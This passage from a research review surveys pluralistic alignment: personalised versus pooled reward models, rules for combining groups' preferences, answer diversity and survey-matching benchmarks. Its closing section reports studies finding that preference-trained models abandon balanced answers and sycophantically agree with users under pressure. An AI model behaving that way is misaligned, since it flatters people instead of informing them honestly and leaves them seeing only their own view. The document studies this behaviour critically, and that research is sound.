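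Ryan and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding personal information to the pooled reward. A language model guessed why a user had made certain choices, and the researchers kept the guesses that best predicted the user's other choices. The model then turned these into a short description of the user. Adding the descriptions, with or without examples of past choices, changed the pooled reward's accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, depending on the dataset and model size. All of these changes were within the margin of error.

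Personal information was more useful to a language model with no training on human choices. On PRISM, a 70-billion-parameter judge predicted 54.4% of choices unaided and 57.8% when given selected examples of the user's earlier choices. Demographic details did not help (53.9%). Even with the examples, the judge did worse than the pooled reward of the same size, which predicted 63.5%.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. One dataset contained the choices of real people, the five most active annotators in a collection of rated summaries. On that dataset, all but one of the methods performed about as well as the ordinary pooled reward. The exception, which gave a 7-billion-parameter language model three of the annotator's earlier choices as examples, did little better than guessing.

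Modelling each annotator separately could gain little on the summaries, because the majority's choice matched each annotator's own choice between 81% and 87% of the time. If annotators pick their usual favourite 90% of the time, which is roughly as consistent as Dong and colleagues expect people to be, even a perfect model of one annotator would beat a perfect model of the majority by only three to nine points. Eldagla and colleagues also reported a null result for individual weights.

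The other two datasets used constructed preferences, and the gap between methods on them reached 36%. In one of them, eight existing reward models stood in for users, and one of these users agreed with the majority on only a third of pairs. The pooled reward failed to predict that user's choices, while a separate reward for each user succeeded. The method with the best average accuracy, which trains on each user's choices and everyone's choices together, only partly recovered the minority user's preferences, so it served that user less well than a separate reward did.

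Personalisation also reduced reward models' accuracy on standard tests of safety and reasoning, by up to 20% on the constructed datasets. Dong and colleagues found this when they took a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' choices. On the summaries, where users mostly agreed, accuracy barely changed. These tests measured reward models, so they don't show how much less safe a trained policy would become.

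### Rules for combining groups

Federated training lets a developer combine groups' preferences while each group keeps its own data and sends only scores to a central server. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treated countries as groups and used their answers to international opinion surveys. For each country, a small model learned to predict the population's answers. Gemma-2B, the language model being trained, ranked the options for a survey question, and each country's model scored that ranking.

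The researchers compared an adaptive rule, which gives more weight to countries with low scores in earlier rounds, with training on the countries' mean, lowest or highest score. The table shows ranking accuracy on one measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for placing the most popular options correctly. Each model was also trained on this measure.

| Training target | Average across countries | Lowest-scoring country |
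|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Imitation of average opinion, without reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The max-min rule, which trains for the lowest-scoring country, gave that country a slightly lower score than training on the mean did. The differences are small and could be chance, but they don't support the max-min rule. The adaptive rule had the best average but not the best minimum. Srewa and colleagues say the adaptive rule gave the worst-served group a score of 0.61, but in their results that figure is the average across countries.

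The adaptive rule also switches to the plain mean when the countries' scores are nearly equal. This seems to have happened much of the time in a second task, where the model predicted the percentage of people choosing each option, and the two rules often gave identical results. The fairness index that triggers the switch measures only how equal the scores are. It would be at its maximum of 1 if two countries both scored 0.2, but 0.92 if they scored 0.9 and 0.5, even though both scores are much higher.

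### What the comparisons add up to

The next table puts these results together. A dash marks a result that gives only an average.

| Method | Baseline | Source of disagreement | Average gain | Gain for the worst-off group | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping all ratings (Ali and colleagues) | Majority labels | 1,095 raters | Toxicity lower by a further 0.084 | – | About three times as many training labels |
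| Three kinds of personal reward, 8B model (Ryan and colleagues) | Pooled reward with more data | Chatbot Arena and PRISM users | 6 to 13 points less accurate | – | Several past choices from each user |
| Personal descriptions added to a pooled reward (Ryan and colleagues) | The same reward without them | Chatbot Arena and PRISM users | −2.5 to +1.4 points | – | Writing and testing a description of each user |
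| A separate reward for each person (Dong and colleagues) | Pooled reward | Five annotators of summaries | About zero | – | One reward model per person |
| Lowest country's score (Srewa and colleagues) | Mean of countries' scores | National surveys | −0.05 | −0.03 | A prediction model for each country |
| Adaptive country weights (Srewa and colleagues) | Mean of countries' scores | National surveys | +0.03 | −0.02 | A prediction model for each country |

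The clearest gain comes from keeping every vote, which single-reward training can already do. On this evidence, personal rewards have not beaten a good pooled reward at predicting real people's choices. But the dashes matter, because several of the alternatives are meant to help people whose preferences are hidden in an average. A method could help a small minority a great deal without noticeably changing the average result.

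### Why gains on constructed groups shrink

Groups constructed by researchers usually disagree about nearly everything, choose without mistakes and supply equal amounts of data. Each person's group is also known or easy to infer. In the dataset that Dong and colleagues took from Jang and colleagues' work, at least 30% of users opposed the majority on 98% of pairs, compared with only 27% of the pairs of summaries.

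The table shows how much this matters in a calculation with two groups. The pooled reward predicts the majority's favourite in each pair, or picks at random if the groups are the same size. The personal reward predicts the favourite of the group it assigns the person to. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Situation | Pooled accuracy | Personal accuracy | Average gain | Gain for the smaller group |
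|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups disagree on every pair and never make mistakes | 50.0% | 100.0% | +50.0 | – |
| They disagree on only 27% of pairs | 86.5% | 100.0% | +13.5 | – |
| People pick their favourite only 80% of the time | 71.9% | 80.0% | +8.1 | – |
| The system puts one person in five in the wrong group | 71.9% | 76.8% | +4.9 | – |
| The groups are split 90:10 | 78.4% | 76.8% | −1.6 | +13.0 |

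A method that gains 50 points on constructed users is slightly worse than the pooled reward on average. Members of the majority do worse when the system places them in the wrong group. The minority still gains 13 points, because the pooled reward was so often wrong about their preferences. The method would look like a failure on a benchmark that reported only the average, but some developers might gladly accept the trade-off.

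A developer can reduce the harm to the majority by treating everyone as a majority member until their choices provide strong evidence otherwise. Minority members then have to make more comparisons before they benefit. In Dong and colleagues' constructed data, Group Preference Optimization needed 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to come close to a reward trained on that user's full data. After Ryan and colleagues' filtering, the median Chatbot Arena user had seven comparisons and the median PRISM participant had 22.

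Uneven sampling adds another difficulty, which the table leaves out because its calculation assumes perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences. With a 90:10 split, the majority supplies nine times as much data, so estimates of the minority's preferences have about three times the standard error of those for the majority.

### Evidence from deployed models

All of these comparisons used research models, so they don't show whether any developer has used such a method in a deployed model, or how well it worked there. Ryan and colleagues came closest to testing a real product's feature. They imitated ChatGPT's memory by giving an AI judge a running list of facts about each user, taken from earlier conversations. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this changed accuracy from 56.7% to 57.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 54.2% on PRISM, both within the margin of error. This kind of memory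 feature personalises the prompt and doesn't require a separate reward, so finding it in a product isn't evidence that the developer changed how it pools preferences.

A developer could provide much better evidence by training two versions of the same model, one with a pooled reward and one with an alternative, and randomly assigning users to them. It could then publish users' ratings of the answers by group, along with accuracy and safety results. Ryan and colleagues point out that a company can learn from hundreds of conversations with the same person, while academic researchers have no comparable dataset of real users. With that much data per person, personal rewards might do better than they have in academic tests.

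## Do more varied answers represent more people?

Methods such as DivPO make a model's answers more varied without using information about who wants which answer. They could help outvoted people if more varied answers also express more of the views people hold. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as representing people, which researchers define in at least three ways.

### Three targets

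Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined and named the three targets in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their made-up figures, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to do so with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access.

Under Overton pluralism, the model covers every reasonable view, so its answer would describe all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a specified perspective. If a user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, its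 answer should follow from that priority. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the kind of match Group Distributional Preference Optimization aims for.

Only distributional pluralism requires answers that change from one sample to the next. A model can cover all the views by giving the same three-sided answer every time, and it can follow each user's perspective while always giving that user the same answer. But varied answers don't necessarily match the population's shares, as shown in the table, whose last column gives the total variation distance between the model's shares and the population's.

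| How the model answers | Positions in each answer | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| "Expand broadly" every time, in a hundred different wordings | 1 of 3 | 0.50 |
| All three positions every time, in nearly the same words | 3 of 3 | – |
| Each position a third of the time | 1 of 3 | 0.17 |
| The three positions 20%, 30% and 50% of the time | 1 of 3 | 0.30 |
| The three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | 1 of 3 | 0 |

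The model that reverses the shares is exactly as varied as the population, but it gives the least popular position most often. The model that gives each position a third of the time is more varied than the population and still misrepresents it.

A model can match the whole population perfectly and still make large errors about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's other example, two groups support A at rates of 80% and 20%, and the model swaps the two rates. Its distance from the whole population is 0, but its distance from each group is 0.6. If asked to answer as a member of one group, it would give the other group's majority view four times in five. The model therefore meets the distributional target for the population but fails badly at steering.

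### How alike models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied language models' answers were to requests that real people had made to a chatbot. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, reporting detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then scored the similarity of pairs of answers by comparing numerical representations of their text, with 1 as the maximum score.

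When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8, because any two answers to one request share a subject, a language and often a length, however different their ideas are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median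 similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

It is also unclear how varied people's answers would be. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests, and they acknowledge that the unrelated pairs give only a sense of scale. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

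The repetition persists in more recent models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics, and the average similarity between answers from the same model was again about 0.8. For time, one of the least varied topics, 80.5% of the answers used a river.

The same study tests whether answers can vary more in wording than in content. The researchers changed the request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. This raised the effective rank of a model's answers, roughly the number of independent directions in which they differ, from 17.4 to 28.9. A language model then sorted the answers by their main idea. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Among the answers that the model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell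 from 48% to about 35%. But the model could not classify 39% to 45% of the answers to the most effective rewordings, compared with 20% before the changes, so the count of ideas is uncertain.

A similar test on political questions might turn out differently, because metaphors aren't opinions. But in this test, a measure of textual variety rose by two-thirds without a clear increase in the number of ideas. A high score on DivPO's diversity measures therefore doesn't guarantee that differently worded answers express different viewpoints.

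### Scores for answers that divide people

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores match people's ratings. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with the probabilities 56 language models assigned to each answer. The scores matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed strongly or when answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models don't recognise when different answers are equally good.

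Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect judge. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points around an answer's true average. The mean of 25 ratings then has a standard error of 0.24 points. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a judge that predicted them exactly would have a correlation of 0.90 with the measured averages. Among answers of similar quality, where the standard deviation might be 0.15 points, the same judge's correlation would be 0.53. Answers that divide people pose a similar problem, because their average ratings tend to cluster near the middle of the scale.

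The comparison also uses only the average rating, so even if a reward model matched it perfectly, a developer might learn nothing from the model about the minority. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. In 2024 they tested for disagreement directly and found that ordinary reward models can't pick out divisive pairs.

### Opinion surveys before and after training

Researchers can use opinion surveys to check both how varied a model's answers are and how accurately they reflect people's. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained models with versions trained further to follow instructions and suit users. Using GlobalOpinionQA and a personality questionnaire, they measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's. On the American survey answers, the distance rose with further training from 0.43 to 0.56 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.36 to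 0.52 for Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3.

The later versions were further from people's answers in every comparison except GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that the two models replacing OpenAI's withdrawn originals were a true before-and-after pair. The later versions also concentrated their answers on fewer options. Since developers had combined supervised fine-tuning with preference training, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of either.

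In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in newer models. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, and the usual further training worsened the match in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 on a task about random draws from an urn. The table gives results for two of the datasets, including one drawn from the Habermas Machine studies. The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, the square of the distance in the 2024 study, so they can't be compared directly with those above. The last column shows results for the researchers' own training method.

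| Dataset | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Gemma 3 | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Qwen3 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Llama 3.1 | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Habermas Machine | Gemma 3 | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Habermas Machine | Qwen3 | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Habermas Machine | Llama 3.1 | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

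A comparison like this requires the pretrained model, and companies often restrict access to it. Outside researchers therefore can't easily repeat the test on the leading commercial systems.

### Learning the spread from people's own answers

Sorensen and colleagues (2025) compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources and set some aside for testing. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, trains a pretrained model on the rest. Many of the tasks consist of one person's answers to a series of questions. Some are collections of interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given form, and others are random draws from a known distribution. A training example usually begins with a description of the task, followed by several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer from everything before it. The loss counts only the answers. The researchers leave the description out of a fifth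 of the examples, so that the model has to infer the task from the answers alone.

When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description to go on, so the best it can do is spread its probability as the population does. Suppose 60% of people choose A. A model that gives A probability q has an average loss of

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. It penalises overconfidence, rising to 1.58 at q = 0.98, which is roughly what single-reward training produces from the same vote at β = 0.1. Training on this loss also teaches the model to steer from the population's distribution towards a person's views as more of that person's answers appear.

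The Spectrum-tuned models matched people's answers better than the pretrained models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The researchers had not used any of the datasets in these comparisons for training. The Spectrum-tuned models also gave over 90% of the probability to the permitted options, while the pretrained models gave them about 50%.

The results on steering are more modest. In one test, Gemma 3 was given between one and 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. The Spectrum-tuned version was right 42.6% of the time, the pretrained version 42.1% and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%. Their average losses differed more, at 1.36, 1.50 and 4.10 respectively. Instruction tuning had barely changed Gemma's accuracy, but it had made the model assign far too much probability to its guesses.

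Spectrum Tuning also increased output diversity. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, Gemma 3 trained with this method gave 40.5 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, against 6.2 for the better of the other two versions. Variety and representation both improved in this case, but some changes to the method improved one and worsened the other. One variant, which changed the starting values of the tokens that mark the format, matched people's answers slightly better than the standard version (a divergence of 0.063 against 0.069) but gave fewer distinct valid answers (28 against 37). Another variant, trained on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, gave more distinct valid answers than the pretrained models when given only a description of the task (13 against 6) but matched people's answers less well (0.111 against 0.083). Training on the same number of examples from the researchers'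 own collection gave a divergence of 0.086.

These are side experiments on three fairly small models, and some variants differ only slightly. Still, the results suggest that the kind of data matters more than variety itself. A model can learn which answers people give, and how often, from records of people's answers, but not from a method that only favours unusual answers.

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability. They are also not built to be chat assistants, and often ignored requirements such as a word limit.

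### One answer that states several views

Multiple-choice surveys force a model to pick one option, but in ordinary use it can describe several. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B before and after Meta trained it for chat. The paper asked each version 434 short questions on disputed subjects, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4 classify every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

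The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no, and its five answers often differed. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its five answers were more alike, with an average vocabulary overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the pretrained model. Llama 2 7B is also one of the models that moved away from people's survey answers in the 2024 comparison by Sorensen and colleagues. So the further training seems to have made the model worse at reproducing the spread of opinion but better at describing more than one side, even as its answers became less varied.

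Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost useful information. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, the pretrained model's answers contained material that the chat model left out, but GPT-4 usually rated those answers as unhelpful. This is reassuring about the general quality of the chat model's answers, but it is weaker evidence about minority views, because GPT-4 judged both what was missing and what was helpful, and its judgments may differ from those of people who hold such views.

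The chat model's answers to the disputed questions were also about eleven times as long, which gave it more room for a second view. Presenting both views isn't always right, however. One of the questions was about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a balanced answer to it would mislead. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) recognise this danger of false balance and suggest that models state how much support each view has, though they note that current models have difficulty expressing certainty well.

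Several benchmarks from 2026 measure coverage in more detail. OvertonBench estimates the proportion of reasonable perspectives on a question that a model's answer includes. Its study had 1,208 participants, according to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts the measure to test statements written for factions of AI agents that stand in for lawmakers. Each agent rates how well a statement represents its perspective. Every faction counts equally whatever its size, which suits a test of coverage, but the score can't show whether factions are represented in proportion to their size. The paper notes that longer texts could inflate the score, which is also a problem for the Llama 2 comparison.

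Neutral answers don't necessarily cover more views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that OvertonBench scores have a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. One possible reason is that an answer can avoid taking sides by leaving out what each side believes. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out that a refusal, the extreme case, can have no political slant and still satisfy nobody. That paper instead defines neutrality by how much people on opposing sides of the particular issue approve of an answer.

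Two other benchmarks take their viewpoints from what people have written. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which groups the opinions in real online discussions and has a model judge which groups appear in an answer. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) finds recurring perspectives in human reviews. It then measures how many of them a model's reviews cover and, separately, how closely their frequencies match those in the human reviews, so that a high score on one measure can't hide a low score on the other. It also compares the model's reviews with an equally large held-out sample of human reviews, a human baseline that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks.

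*PERSPECTRA* (2026) instead tests whether models can count the opinions in a set of arguments, match arguments to opinions and tell which side the arguments support. These skills may help a model cover several views, but a model that recognises an opinion won't necessarily include it in its own answers. The benchmark draws on Reddit, and only part of its data was checked by hand.

Models can also be trained for coverage. The earlier Modular Pluralism system collects comments from several models that represent different communities and uses another model to combine them into an answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to write this kind of answer by itself. Neither approach requires a model to give varied answers to repeated requests. Wu and Bodhwani looked for work that measured coverage separately by country or social group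 and found none that met their criteria, so it is hard to say whether a model that covers the main views in a population covers the disagreements within a smaller group equally well.

### When the user takes a side

A model may begin with a balanced answer and abandon it once the user objects. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that tests of pluralism miss this because they examine sets of answers rather than what happens within a conversation. Suppose everyone who asks about car-free streets first states an opinion, and the model agrees with each of them. Across all users, its answers would match the population's 50%, 30% and 20% split, but nobody would have seen a view other than their own.

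Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three requirements for a conversation on a question of values. The model should make clear that a view is one of several, point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only when given reasons, not when the user just repeats a point more firmly. They turn these requirements into a Pluralistic Repair Score, which is meant to distinguish principled changes of position from giving in.

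Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a sample of 198 and GPT-4o with a sample of 100, and describe the result as a small-scale illustration. Both models tended to move towards the user's view and scored poorly on the quality of their reasons. Both had already been through preference training, so the test can't show that this training caused the behaviour, and newer models have since replaced them. The reasoning score also depends on a judgement about what counts as a principled reason, which the researchers accept is open to dispute.

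The case that models generally tend to agree with users is stronger because it rests on other cited research. Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in preference-trained models from several major developers. They also found that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that contradicts them. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically how training amplifies agreement when answers that endorse the user's belief receive higher rewards on average. These findings make it plausible that models give up balanced answers under pressure, but there is still little direct evidence that they do so on questions of values.

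It may be difficult to reduce this behaviour without making models less steerable. A model should give one side when a user asks for the best case for car-free streets. But a user who says they like car-free streets and then asks what the city should do hasn't asked the model to leave out the objections. Both users may prefer the one-sided answer, so comparing two answers would record the same choice for each.
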